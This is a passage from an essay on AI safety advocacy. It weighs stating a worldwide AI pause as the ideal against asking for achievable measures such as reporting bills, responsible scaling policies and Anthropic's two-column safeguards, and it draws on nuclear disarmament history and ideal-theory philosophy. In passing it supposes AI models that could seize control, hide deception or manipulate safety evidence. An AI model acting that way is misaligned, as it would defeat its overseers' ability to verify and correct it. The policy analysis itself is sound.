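Another objection is to asking everyone to state the ideal. In the 2023 discussion under *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, the commenter who feared a purity test compared it to making all climate scientists say that ending capitalism would solve climate change. The commenter thought the statement was true but useless. Even if climate change were dangerous enough to justify sacrificing the whole economy, advocating that wouldn't help, because there are much more effective ways to cut emissions than starting a communist revolution.

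Another commenter disputed the comparison between pausing AI and ending capitalism to solve climate change, arguing that ending capitalism might not solve it, depending on what replaced capitalism. A revolution would also require people to cause an enormous disruption, while a pause would require them to refrain from causing one. Most importantly, the commenter argued, a successful communist revolution still wouldn't be the most effective climate policy, but a good enough pause would be the most effective AI policy if it succeeded.

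The last of these points is right and important. Someone choosing between a carbon tax and a clean-energy subsidy learns nothing useful from hearing that a revolution might also cut emissions, but a senator choosing between AI bills learns how serious the researchers advising him think the danger is when they tell him a worldwide halt would be safest. The point about disruption is weaker, because a halt that included chips would disrupt a very large industry, whatever one calls it.

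The reply doesn't remove the worry about listeners, though. The first commenter feared that a cause suffers when its experts have to endorse its most extreme proposal, and a senator might recoil from a halt as quickly as from a revolution. Experts who doubt the proposal may also leave, or sign without believing it, and then the senator learns less from their signatures. The commenter said this had hurt many causes but gave only the imaginary case of the climate scientists, so it is hard to judge how often it happens.

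The objection is to compelling colleagues to say the sentence, so it gives a researcher no reason to keep quiet if she believes the sentence herself. One critic in the discussion of *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* disputed the essay's account of what people in AI safety believed, but still thought it good for people to state clearly what ideal government policy would look like.

### Leicht's argument about coalitions

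Leicht wrote for people who care mainly about catastrophe and argued that even they should oppose a pause. Some of them had been encouraged when Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, expressed sympathy with the concerns behind the Sanders bill, but Leicht thought this was the wrong kind of bipartisanship. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster, so they need support from moderates. Moderates distrust an idea that comes from the populist wings of both parties, because they worry about looking radical and suspect that its supporters haven't thought it through. Sanders and Hawley had agreed before, for instance on capping credit-card interest rates, and little had come of it.

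Leicht was more worried about what would happen if the coalition won. Its members fear different things, including unemployment, environmental damage, the power of technology companies and human extinction. They had easily worked together against preemption, the attempt to stop states from making their own AI laws, because people can oppose the same bill for unrelated reasons. But to pass a law, they have to agree on its contents, and the people worried about extinction have one of the smallest lobbies. In negotiations, he expected that group to get a pause but perhaps not the export ban that should go with it, or limits on releasing models but not on what companies do with them internally.

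The political calendar makes this worse, because politicians want a victory to campaign on before the presidential primaries and an international treaty takes far longer than a domestic moratorium. Leicht therefore expected Congress to pass the moratorium and promise to deal with the treaty later, which he thought would be worse than passing nothing.

This is a serious argument against asking Congress for a pause in 2026. It applies much less to a conditional assessment, which doesn't require a coalition or a bill. It still creates a problem for people who only state the ideal in public. Leicht noted that Sanders had taken up the safety advocates' arguments and spoken publicly with some of them, so their warnings can help build support for a bill they would never have written. But Leicht wrote months before Amodei said that a truly global and verifiable pause would be worth doing. It is harder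 for moderates to dismiss the idea as fringe when the head of a leading AI company has said this.

Leicht's alternative has three steps:

1. Governments pass overlapping rules on transparency, safety reports, coordination between companies and protection for whistleblowers, and hire people who can use the information. He thought this was going "pretty well".
2. They build a closely supervised market of independent assessors who check whether companies keep their promises.
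3. They use what the assessors find to design narrow laws that fix specific failures.

Leicht thought this could be in place within months to years, as long as AI policy didn't get caught up in a presidential primary. Our advocate's reporting bill belongs to the first step. He deliberately leaves the third step open because he doesn't think anyone yet knows enough about the technology to specify it.

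Leicht's plan leaves its strongest measures until last, and they don't yet exist. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much time there is. Leicht believes AI development is going unusually well: limits on hardware keep progress gradual, several private companies compete at the front, and democracies control most of the supply chain. Someone who expects an AI takeover within three years would worry that those measures will come too late. Leicht set out to persuade people who fear catastrophe, whatever their other views, but his alternative will appeal mainly to those who share his view of the timing.

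### Asking for a conditional pause

In 2023 several people argued for a demand that was stronger than a reporting bill but easier to win than a worldwide halt. Hubinger made this case in *RSPs are pauses done right* while working at Anthropic, whose scaling policy he had helped to draft. He was glad that people were campaigning for a pause, because this built public support for regulation, but he thought the call for a pause was too vague for a company or government to act on. He argued that anyone who wants a pause and not a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it, so they should ask for that condition directly.

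In Hubinger's plan, companies would first promise to stop at stated levels of capability. While models were still weak, testers could show that a model could not seize control even if it tried. The companies would admit in their policies that nobody yet knew how to show that a stronger model was safe. Governments would then turn the promises into law. A company whose models might be able to take over would have to stop until researchers understood such models well enough to rule out hidden deception. If researchers never managed this, the pause would never end. Hubinger thought the plan was also the most likely way to get a full stop.

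Such a request avoids some of the losses described above. Companies give up possible future profits, which they part with more readily than present ones. Because test results trigger the limits, an advocate doesn't have to say when models will become dangerous. People who doubt that today's methods will ever produce AGI can also agree to the policy, because if they are right it will never restrict anyone. Once most companies have made the promise, a government has an obvious reason to impose it on the few that haven't.

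Like the critic of the "resource mindset", Hubinger denied that the supply of influence is fixed. He cited research finding that American presidents' victories in Congress tend to lead to more victories. On this view, a successful ask uses up little influence, so advocates should start with something they can win and use the reputation it brings. The research supports this less than it appears to, because a president with a large majority will win many votes in a row whether or not each victory makes the next one easier.

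Another contributor to the 2023 debate on pausing made a similar case. They thought a conditional pause might last longer than an immediate one, because people would be more willing to stop once they had seen clear evidence of danger, and researchers would have more powerful models to study in the meantime. They tentatively ranked a permanent ban on progress towards AGI among the best outcomes, but set it aside as unrealistic after one paragraph of their essay.

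The contributor admitted that a conditional pause is harder to explain. A public campaign has room for about five words, and "pause once a model fails these tests" is already longer. Joseph Miller defended PauseAI's simplicity, arguing that a policy stated in the campaign's name is harder to distort than a vague goal such as environmental justice. The Sanders bill is evidence against this, because by the time the demand for a pause reached Congress, it had become a ban on building data centres in one country.

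A deeper problem with the conditional ask is that it could require a longer pause than governments might accept. When commenters questioned Christiano's estimate that very good scaling policies could cut the risk tenfold, one couldn't see how a pause of a few years would do so much. Christiano answered in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that if making AI safe turned out to be extremely hard, very good policies would force a much longer pause. He didn't know whether governments would accept that, but thought they were much more likely to if there were good standards and clear evidence of danger.

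He was also imagining international regulation, with export controls against countries that refused to take part. He believed this needed much less political will than an immediate moratorium, though he called that debatable. The tenfold reduction therefore belongs to an ambitious version of the policy. The early wins that made the policy look feasible came from companies' voluntary promises, and Anthropic has since loosened its own promise to stop. An advocate can't use those wins to show that the ambitious version is feasible, or credit voluntary promises with the tenfold reduction.

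Critics thought the promises were weak from the start. A commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* defended the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause and argued that a company deciding for itself when to resume faces the same competition that made it hurry. They wanted outside bodies to keep the pause in force until developers showed that continuing was safe.

Hubinger was confident that developers could scale up their models at least a hundredfold before the world was in danger. Greg Colbourn, a supporter of an immediate halt, replied that this was only a couple of years of progress, and asked why anyone would leave so little margin. Hubinger expected AI's growing economic impact to give governments many more chances to strengthen the rules. A weak rule now could then become a strong one later, unless Colbourn was right about the timing, in which case there might be no time to strengthen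 it.

Karnofsky's 2026 warning about overreach applies to conditional promises too. He wanted to reduce risk as much as possible relative to the burden on business. He argued that when a company commits to an expensive safeguard that does little good, its safety staff lose time to compliance, other employees follow the letter of the rule while ignoring its purpose, and many people eventually come to dislike safety policies in general. He said this might be different if the public wanted to treat AI like nuclear power, but it didn't yet. His employer benefits from lighter commitments, which is a reason to examine his argument carefully but not to think it false. Because he was describing a company's internal rules, his argument is weaker evidence about how a senator would respond to a request.

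### SB 1047 and the value of modesty

One campaigner for a mass movement argued in 2026 that modest requests neither protect goodwill nor reduce resistance, citing SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. The bill covered only very large or expensive models. It required their developers to take reasonable care, publish safety plans, pay for yearly outside audits and be able to shut a model down in an emergency, and it protected whistleblowers. Several leading AI companies still fought it. The campaigner concluded that the companies would oppose any law strong enough to matter, so advocates had gained nothing by asking for so little.

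Asking for less did get a law passed in California. In September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill from a state senator whose earlier bill he had vetoed. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, but it leaves out the earlier bill's audits and shutdown requirement. The failed bill may have helped, since Newsom commissioned an expert report after his veto and SB 53 drew on it. A campaigner who puts the chance of doom at 80% could fairly reply that SB 53 passed because it requires so little of companies, and that publishing safety frameworks won't lower that chance much.

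People who work in Washington disagree about whether small requests do better there. One commenter pointed to the farm lobby, which quietly makes friends with everybody and collects tens of billions of dollars in subsidies each year. Another, with long experience of the city, answered that Congress now passes few bills, and that most of those are sweeping laws or huge must-pass packages. That doesn't clearly favour ambitious requests, because lawmakers often add small measures to those packages, and a reporting requirement could be added this way while a worldwide halt could not.

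Candour may also earn goodwill. The participant who had questioned policymakers about their meetings found that many were curious about the more radical scenarios, including AI systems that rapidly improve themselves. If our advocate tells the senator that she would prefer a worldwide halt but is asking only for the reporting bill, he may trust her more about the bill because she has admitted something that could hurt her case. He would have more reason to distrust her if he first learned of this preference from a lobbyist.

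## The case for stating the ideal and the achievable side by side

An advocate can put both policies into one statement. Ours might tell the senator, "The safest course would be a worldwide halt that the major powers could verify. I don't expect one soon, and I'm not asking you for it. I'm asking you to sponsor this reporting bill, which would be worth having even if there is never a halt." She has separated her view of what would be safest from her request, so he still has only one request to answer.

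She has to explain how the two policies fit together, or the senator may wonder why someone who fears extinction is asking for safety reports. She also has to believe that the bill won't make a halt harder to get. If she thought the reports would persuade officials that the problem was under control, telling him about both policies would only show him that they conflict.

### Two statements from October 2023

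Christiano and Karnofsky had both worked on getting companies to adopt RSPs, and people wanted to know whether they would prefer a pause. Both answered publicly in the same week.

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano considered three situations. He thought that if the whole world made reducing catastrophic risk its priority, a global pause that included hardware would reduce the risk significantly further. If governments merely shared his view of the risk, they should already be requiring better protections before anyone trained a larger model, or limiting how fast the computing power behind the biggest models grew. Under actual conditions, he wanted companies to adopt responsible scaling policies (RSPs). He didn't want the global pause "to be the only option on the table" because it would be costly and hard to achieve.

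He also explained that a company that writes down in an RSP when it would have to stop needs to prepare for stopping, and that outsiders can then judge whether its conditions are strict enough. Regulators can later borrow its tests and learn from its experience. He predicted that RSPs would make effective regulation more likely, and said he would have significant reservations about them if he thought they would make it less likely. When he had argued for RSPs, the likely alternative was usually less action.

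Because Christiano had stated the ideal openly, readers could argue about how good it was. One commenter estimated that even if a strong international treaty came into force, it would cut the risk of catastrophe only from about 60% to about 50%, because making AI safe might be very hard and the treaty would be difficult to enforce. Another, who had helped to draft some of Anthropic's testing methods, agreed with Christiano that a single company or country could defend continuing AI development, but thought it was not sensible for the world as a whole. They wrote that if they ran the world, they would not be scaling up the systems of the time. A senator who heard only that these people supported RSPs would have missed both their agreement about the ideal and their dispute over how much it would achieve.

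*We're Not Ready* also explains why Karnofsky wanted a long halt to work on general AI, chips and algorithms. He put the chance of a world run by AI systems with the wrong goals somewhere between 10% and 90% if people developed advanced AI soon and in roughly the current way. He also saw more than a 10% chance that AI would transform the world within a few years, too soon for adequate protections. He hadn't favoured a pause a few years earlier, but he changed his mind because researchers could already learn a great deal from existing models, and because he could no longer rule out that a slightly larger one would be dangerous.

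He then described the people he would need to persuade. Some thought the risks were far-fetched, some thought companies would solve the problems as they went along, and some thought the risks were small and cared more about keeping the United States ahead. He expected all of them to resist an immediate halt, but thought they might accept one that began only under certain conditions. People could accept those conditions and still believe that others might justify a pause, so campaigners could press for stricter conditions later.

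Karnofsky described RSPs as a "robustly good compromise" with people who disagreed with him. One critic objected that people who wanted more caution had strongly criticised RSPs. Karnofsky replied that he had meant people who wanted less caution, because a compromise with them was the most likely to produce progress at the time. This is a reasonable choice for someone trying to get a measure adopted, but it means he promoted a policy a good deal weaker than the one he preferred, so readers needed to hear about both.

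Karnofsky opened the essay by disclosing that he was married to the president of Anthropic and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, and said the views were his own. Greg Colbourn, who supported an immediate halt, wrote that the first half of the essay was very close to his view, and asked how much these ties explained why Karnofsky came to favour RSPs.

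Nobody can answer that from outside, but the ties affect the credibility of the two halves of the statement differently. The halt Karnofsky described would have stopped the main work of both companies. His household stood to lose money if readers acted on it, which makes his account of the ideal more credible. His preference for RSPs would have let the companies continue, so readers have good reason to check those arguments more carefully. If he had published only his preference for RSPs, Colbourn would have had less to compare it with.

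### Anthropic's two columns

A company can use the same format for its own promises. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a rewrite led by Karnofsky that took effect in February, divides the company's safeguards into two columns. One lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and the other lists "ambitious industry-wide recommendations".

Anthropic explained the split as a response to a collective action problem, in which parties acting alone can't get a result they could get together. The risk from AI depends on what every leading developer does. If one careful company stops to improve its safeguards while the rest continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the company that stopped falls too far behind to do useful safety research. Anthropic therefore says it will promote the industry-wide recommendations but can't commit to following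 them alone.

Karnofsky himself is less hopeful. He wrote in February 2026 that the race did not fit the prisoner's dilemma, the usual model of a collective action problem, in which both sides would be better off if both held back. He thought some companies close behind the leaders would treat another company's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. If he is right, a company that offers to hold back when everyone else does may never have to do so unless governments force the others to join.

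The columns differ most at the threshold for automated research, where AI systems greatly speed up the development of better AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective in July and still the current version in early December, sets two ways to reach it. Either the models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic has rewritten this definition since February but left the two columns almost unchanged:

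| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends for every leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders misuse or steal a model | Complete ambitious security research, and become better at defeating its own safeguards than the participants in its bug-bounty programmes | Show that no user or thief, even with a powerful state's help, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
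| Someone inside the company misuses a model | Keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour | Show that malicious staff with full access, up to the chief executive, would get no significant help in causing one |
| A model acts on dangerous goals | Test its behaviour systematically, partly by examining its internal workings | Show that this is unlikely, allowing for the chance that AI systems have manipulated the evidence |

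Anthropic's own plans are mostly activities, which it can complete whatever its competitors do. Its recommendations are results that a developer would have to demonstrate with "a strong argument". Anthropic could carry out all of its plans and still be unable to make those arguments, and it acknowledges that it can't guarantee the safety of AI this advanced. It does promise to publish its findings and have at least one independent expert review them.

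In the industry column, Anthropic doesn't recommend a pause at any threshold. It says only that outside bodies would ideally decide which arguments are good enough, though a reader might infer a conditional pause, in which a developer without a strong argument should stop. Its explicit commitments to delay are in an appendix and apply only to Anthropic. It would delay its work if it had a clear lead in building such a model, or if all its competitors had strong safety measures that it had not yet matched. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

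Karnofsky wanted the industry column to be something Anthropic could urge governments to enforce if political will suddenly increased. He compared it to drug regulation, in which a company has to show that its product is safe. That is much more ambitious than a reporting bill, but it leaves out the halt on chips and algorithms that he described in 2023. The omission may be sincere, since Dario Amodei, who runs the company, called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The column also leaves out milder measures that Anthropic does support, which is harder to explain. In June, according to *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the company said that AI developers, including itself, should prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors. The version of the column it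 issued a month later doesn't recommend one.

### A distant goal with near steps

The best-known precedent is "A World Free of Nuclear Weapons", a January 2007 *Wall Street Journal* article by George Shultz, William Perry, Henry Kissinger and Sam Nunn. Shultz and Kissinger had been Republican secretaries of state, Perry a Democratic defence secretary, and Nunn the Democratic chair of the Senate's armed services committee. They endorsed outright the goal of abolishing nuclear weapons, and listed steps that governments could start taking at once.

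They wanted countries to give leaders more warning time before a launch, reduce their nuclear arsenals, get rid of short-range weapons meant for forward bases, and secure their bomb-making materials. They also wanted a worldwide end to the production of these materials for weapons, and a new effort to get the US Senate to ratify the nuclear test ban treaty. Each of these steps would be useful even if no country ever gave up its last bomb. They argued that people would not see the steps as fair or urgent without the goal of eliminating nuclear weapons, or see that goal as realistic without the steps.

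Governments later took some of the steps. President Barack Obama adopted the goal in a speech in Prague in April 2009, adding that it might not be reached in his lifetime, and met the four men at the White House the next month. In 2010 the United States and Russia signed New START, which limited each to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Kissinger and Shultz publicly urged the Senate to ratify it. World leaders held four summits on nuclear security between 2010 and 2016, and Ukraine and several other countries gave up all their highly enriched uranium, which can be used to make bombs.

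It is hard to know how much of this the article caused, because the previous arms treaty was due to expire in December 2009 and the two countries would probably have negotiated a replacement anyway. To win Republican votes for New START, Obama also promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads. Part of the money promised to secure the near step therefore made the distant goal less likely.

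Disarmament has since gone backwards in important ways. The US Senate never ratified the test ban, and Russia withdrew its own ratification in 2023. No treaty stops countries from making material for bombs. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. The world had roughly 26,000 warheads when the article appeared and has roughly 12,000 now, mostly because the United States and Russia dismantled weapons they had already retired. China's arsenal has more than doubled, to about 600.

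The record supports a modest claim for the two-part message. Naming a distant goal didn't prevent New START and may have helped make the treaty a priority, but it didn't keep governments moving towards the goal once relations between the great powers worsened. An AI treaty would face the same difficulty, and the added risk that a rival could gain a decisive advantage within months.

The four writers also had an advantage that few advocates have, because nobody could easily dismiss Kissinger as a naive idealist about nuclear weapons. He could name an extreme-sounding goal without losing the credibility he needed to argue for modest steps. Still, Harold Brown, a former defence secretary, and John Deutch, a former director of the CIA, replied later in 2007 that even aspiring to abolition was counterproductive, though they supported strong measures against the spread of nuclear weapons. Like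 many senators listening to our advocate, they could tell the goal from the steps and still thought that stating the goal did harm.

### When people hear only half

When a speaker states both an ideal and an achievable policy, some listeners remember only one of them. The Nobel committee gave special weight to Obama's vision of a world without nuclear weapons when it awarded him the peace prize in October 2009. In Prague he had also promised to keep an effective arsenal for as long as other countries had one. The United States went on to plan an expensive replacement of its missiles, submarines and bombers, which would have surprised someone who remembered only the prize.

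AI companies' messages have the same problem. A commenter under *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* predicted that the public would take the phrase "responsible scaling policy" to mean that pushing ahead was as safe as possible. The commenter thought the public needed to hear that companies were taking huge risks because politicians had failed to coordinate. Christiano shared some of this worry about the name. He thought people could reasonably complain that, even with very good RSPs, a private company imposing a 1% risk of extinction was not acting responsibly.

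The clearest case is Anthropic's original promise to pause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the promise always had an escape clause in a footnote. In the first version, the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was reaching the same level of capability without equivalent ones. Many people still understood the promise as binding. Most of them followed AI closely, so even well-informed listeners can miss a qualification. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting the misunderstanding, and Karnofsky has accepted that the company was responsible for it.

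News reports shorten messages further. In September 2026, a photo caption in The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) reported that Anthropic had removed a pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks, but left out the recommendations that replaced it. Two reports on Amodei's November essay would also have given readers different ideas of what had happened. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) described a delay in training, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in general releases. Anyone who saw only the word "pausing" could easily have missed that Amodei opposes a pause in AI development. These few examples don't establish how often this happens, but they show that people may not receive both parts of a message even when both are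 published.

The proposal to keep the ideal off bumper stickers answers part of this objection. The commenter who made it wanted the sentence in METR's introduction to RSPs, in every company's RSP and in proposals for regulation. Everyone with significant influence on policy would then know that many experts considered a global pause ideal, and that their only reason against it was doubt that the world could get the right kind.

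Stating the ideal and the achievable side by side suits policy documents, because their readers, including a senator's staff, have time to take in a condition and can ask about it. Reporters read these documents too, though, so a campaign that keeps the ideal off its posters may still see it in a headline. An advocate can limit the damage by considering what would happen if her audience remembered only one of the two. A senator who remembers only the bill can still sponsor it, but the bill may suffer if he remembers only her ideal, the halt. She should therefore begin and end the meeting with the bill and state the ideal plainly in between.

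### When the ideal becomes a footnote

Stating the ideal only in long documents creates a different risk, that the speaker will mention it once and then act as if it didn't exist. Soon after Karnofsky published *We're Not Ready*, a reader asked him to put something like its passage on pausing at the top of METR's introduction to RSPs. METR revised the introduction in this direction, and Karnofsky pointed the reader to footnote 3 in particular.

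A footnote is better than silence, because a careful reader can learn what METR's staff think and quote it to others. But it does little to create common knowledge, since an official who reads the footnote can't assume that her colleagues have read it too.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons and requires all its members to pursue negotiations in good faith towards the distant goal of disarmament. Countries without the weapons have long complained that the nuclear powers enforce the first obligation and neglect the second. Many of them negotiated a separate treaty banning the weapons, which took effect in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. People who state an ideal without working towards it may lose impatient allies, who leave to campaign for it themselves.

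Whether the ideal affects what the speaker does matters more than where it appears on the page. Christiano's ideal affected what he did, because he judged RSPs partly by whether they would lead to stricter regulation. Anthropic says that the industry column guides both its safety planning and its work on public policy. Its policy also includes one requirement that outsiders can check. If the company decides that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk, and justifies going ahead partly by what its competitors are doing, it must report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with oversight of the company, must also approve the decision. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic had so far lobbied less than its own argument requires, because a company that says only collective action can make AI safe should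 push harder for laws that would produce that action.

### "Only if everyone does"

A company that separates the ideal from the achievable can reclassify an inconvenient promise as an ideal. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic's old policy started with demanding safeguards, which it could relax if competitors did less. Now it starts with easier ones and will strengthen them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. For example, it used to plan for security strong enough to stop a state from stealing its models, and now it only recommends this for the industry, though it hasn't weakened the protections it already had.

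Critics have treated the change as a broken promise. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published in November 2026 as Anthropic prepared to go public, accuses the company of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges" while racing to build AI that improves itself. Its signatories include Soares, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the center itself. The word "quietly" is unfair to the February rewrite, which Anthropic (2026) announced publicly and Karnofsky defended at length, but the rewrite did weaken the promise to pause.

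Karnofsky defends the change by arguing that the old promise made the company's risk assessments less trustworthy. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down, which could have badly damaged the company, and he saw little public benefit in Anthropic stopping alone. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed the line, although he didn't think the company had made any unreasonable decisions. Williams and Freund largely accepted this. They disliked the new policy at first, but decided that openly dropping the promise was better than keeping it and then using the escape clause when it became hard to keep.

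This defence faced its first real test in November 2026. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told prospective shareholders on November 10 that, based on what it expected from future models, it had reached the threshold for automated research. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, the company's private figures implied a 1.97-fold speedup in progress, just short of the required doubling.

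The declaration fits Karnofsky's prediction that a company will admit more when the admission doesn't force it to stop, but it is far from proof, because companies selling shares also have strong legal reasons to disclose their risks. Critics can point out that, by Karnofsky's own account, the old policy would have required a pause or slowdown at a very similar threshold unless much stronger safeguards were in place. Under the current policy, reaching the threshold commits Anthropic to the research, monitoring and reporting in its own column. The company did delay the start of its next large training run from November to January, and it now waits 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones, but it chose these measures itself and can end them.

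Karnofsky also considered how regulators might react to a company that recommends safeguards it won't adopt alone. They might dismiss the recommendations as empty talk, or they might conclude that the company can't keep the risks low without government help and that voluntary promises aren't enough. He thought both readings were partly true and preferred to let regulators see that. But if regulators dismiss the recommendations in the industry column, those recommendations will do little to bring about the collective action they call for. One commenter on his defence said that the weakened promise had been expected, and was sadder that Karnofsky seemed to be avoiding responsibility for getting governments to regulate.

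The condition "only if everyone does" is most credible when the speaker stated it before the promise became hard to keep and is visibly trying to get everyone else to agree. Anthropic's record on timing is mixed, since it had an escape clause from the start but broadened it as the thresholds came closer. Our advocate is in an easier position because she doesn't build AI, so saying that a halt would work only if every major power joined doesn't release her from any promise.

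## Whether choosing among lesser policies requires a picture of the best one

Our advocate can see that a reporting bill is better than no bill even if she has never thought about a worldwide halt. She would find it harder to plan ten years of legislation that way, because the bill she wins this year may change what she can win later. Political philosophers have long argued about a similar question in debates about justice, mostly using examples about mountains. They disagree about whether people need an account of the best arrangement before they can choose sensibly among worse ones.

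### Rawls and Simmons on where to start

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls divided the study of justice into ideal and nonideal theory. Ideal theory describes the principles that would govern a perfectly just society. Rawls assumed that nearly everyone accepts and obeys these principles, and that the society isn't too poor or disorganised to carry them out. He kept the ordinary facts of human psychology, such as people's response to pay. Nonideal theory deals with injustice, including the question of when citizens may break unjust laws. Rawls thought ideal theory had to come first because it gave "the only basis for the systematic grasp of these more pressing problems".

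He used the ideal in at least two ways: as a benchmark for judging how far existing institutions fall short, and as a target for reformers to work towards, usually in gradual steps. Someone could accept either use without the other. Reformers need to know what the ideal is to work towards it, even if they can tell which of two policies is better without knowing it.

In *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010), A. John Simmons defended using an ideal as a target. He thought we should judge a reform by whether it helps a society eventually become fully just, as well as by its short-term effects. A reform can improve things now but prevent later progress toward full justice, or make things slightly worse now but allow that progress.

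Suppose a country has no public health insurance, and its government offers a tax break to employers who insure their workers. More people get insurance, but insurers and the workers who now have good coverage may then fight any plan to cover everybody. A reformer who wants universal insurance therefore has a reason to hesitate before supporting the tax break, and she would miss it if she asked only whether the tax break improves on the current system.

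Simmons and Rawls did not think a distant goal justified every means of reaching it. Rawls later wrote that each step must be morally permissible, politically possible and likely to work.

### Sen's mountains

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that we can compare real societies without an account of perfect justice. openDemocracy, a politics website, gives two of his analogies. To find out whether Kilimanjaro or Mount McKinley is taller, you measure both, and the height of Everest is irrelevant. And even if you are sure that the *Mona Lisa* is the most perfect picture, you still have to look at a Picasso and a Van Gogh to decide which is better. Knowing the best is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for comparing the alternatives. Sen pointed out that people could see that abolishing slavery made a society more just without agreeing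 on what a perfectly just society would be.

This refutes the claim that every comparison between two societies needs an ideal. But the logic of comparison alone doesn't show that an ideal is never needed, because some comparisons do need one. To judge which of two copies of the *Mona Lisa* is more faithful, you need the original. So a defender of the benchmark could say that comparing justice is like comparing faithfulness rather than height.

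That defence has a problem however she measures distance from the ideal. If she counts shared features, she faces the second-best problem, which is that copying more of an ideal can make things worse while part of it is missing. A society in which everyone behaved justly would pay no compensation to victims of injustice, but abolishing compensation wouldn't make ours more just. If she measures something that matters in itself, such as the amount of oppression, she can compare two societies directly and doesn't need to add that a perfect society would have none. The defence would work only if she found some quality of which a just society has exactly the right amount, so that more or less of it would be worse, and it is hard to think of a convincing example.

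Thinking about a perfect society may help people notice what they care about, though thinking about a terrible one may do the same. The ideal may be a useful benchmark for comparing policies, but it isn't necessary.

Sen's mountain analogy doesn't show that an ideal is unnecessary, because a climber needs to know more than which of two peaks is higher. Simmons replied that the heights of two lesser peaks settle which one to climb only if both lie on equally feasible routes to the highest. Ingrid Robeyns, a philosopher who works on inequality, also defended the need for an ideal in *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010). One of her hard cases was a society that could become more just in the long run, but only by sacrificing one generation for later ones.

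In his reply to Robeyns, Sen agreed that planners should consider which routes a decision would open or close. His doctoral thesis in the 1950s had dealt with a problem of this kind, how to choose investments. But he thought planners should do this by comparing whole paths over time, and he did not see why that required a picture of a perfect society.

Suppose a society scores 40 on a 100-point scale of justice. Reform A would raise the score to 60 at once, but would create interests strong enough to block any further change. Reform B would raise it only to 50, but ten years later would allow a second reform that raised it to 90. A is better next year, but over thirty years its yearly scores add up to 60 × 30 = 1,800, while B's add up to 50 × 10 + 90 × 20 = 2,300.

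As Simmons warned, a planner who looked only at the next step would choose wrongly. She has to know that a society could reach 90 after B but not after A, which is the sort of comparison Sen wanted people to make. If she compares every route open to her, she will also learn which one ends best, and she could reasonably call that outcome her ideal. Planning therefore requires a picture of the good outcomes a society might still reach. The perfect score of 100 never enters the calculation, because a society that nobody can reach doesn't affect the choice.

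### Gaus on how little we can see

The planner in that example knew the scores in advance. In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), Gerald Gaus asked what happens when she doesn't know them.

He began by explaining why there should be more than one peak. If a society can have or lack each of ten institutions, there are 1,024 possible societies. Two societies are neighbours if they differ in one institution. If every institution adds or subtracts a fixed amount of justice regardless of the others, a reformer can fix them one at a time and reach the best society without having pictured it. At the other extreme, the institutions affect one another so much that the societies' justice scores are effectively random. Each society then has a one in eleven chance of scoring higher than all ten of its neighbours, so about 93 societies are peaks, where changing any one institution makes things worse. A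 reformer who only ever moves to a more just neighbour will probably stop at a peak other than the best one.

An essay from the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, describes this as the danger of getting stranded at a "local optimum", and gives it as the reason to want a theory of the ideal. But Gaus saw that the interactions that make an ideal useful also make it hard to identify. We can predict fairly well how one new law would change our society. For a society that differs from ours in eight ways, we have to guess how eight changes would affect each other, and nobody has lived in one. In the random case, studying the societies near us would tell us nothing about where the best one is.

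So an ideal can guide reform only if institutions interact enough to make step-by-step improvement fail, but not so much that people can't tell what very different societies would be like. Even then, Gaus argued, people face "The Choice". To pursue the ideal, they may have to give up what he described, in a passage quoted in *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017), as "relatively certain (perhaps large) local improvements in justice", and they may never reach the ideal or may find that it isn't ideal after all. People with different outlooks see more of the possibilities when they search together, but they also disagree more about what they are looking for.

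In the earlier example, suppose the second reform has only a probability *p* of ever following B. Without it, B gives 50 × 30 = 1,500 points, so on average B gives 1,500 + 800*p*. This beats A's certain 1,800 only if *p* is above 37.5%. If the second reform would take twenty years instead of ten, *p* has to be above 75%. A more distant goal therefore needs a higher chance of being reached to justify the same sacrifice, but its chance will usually be lower.

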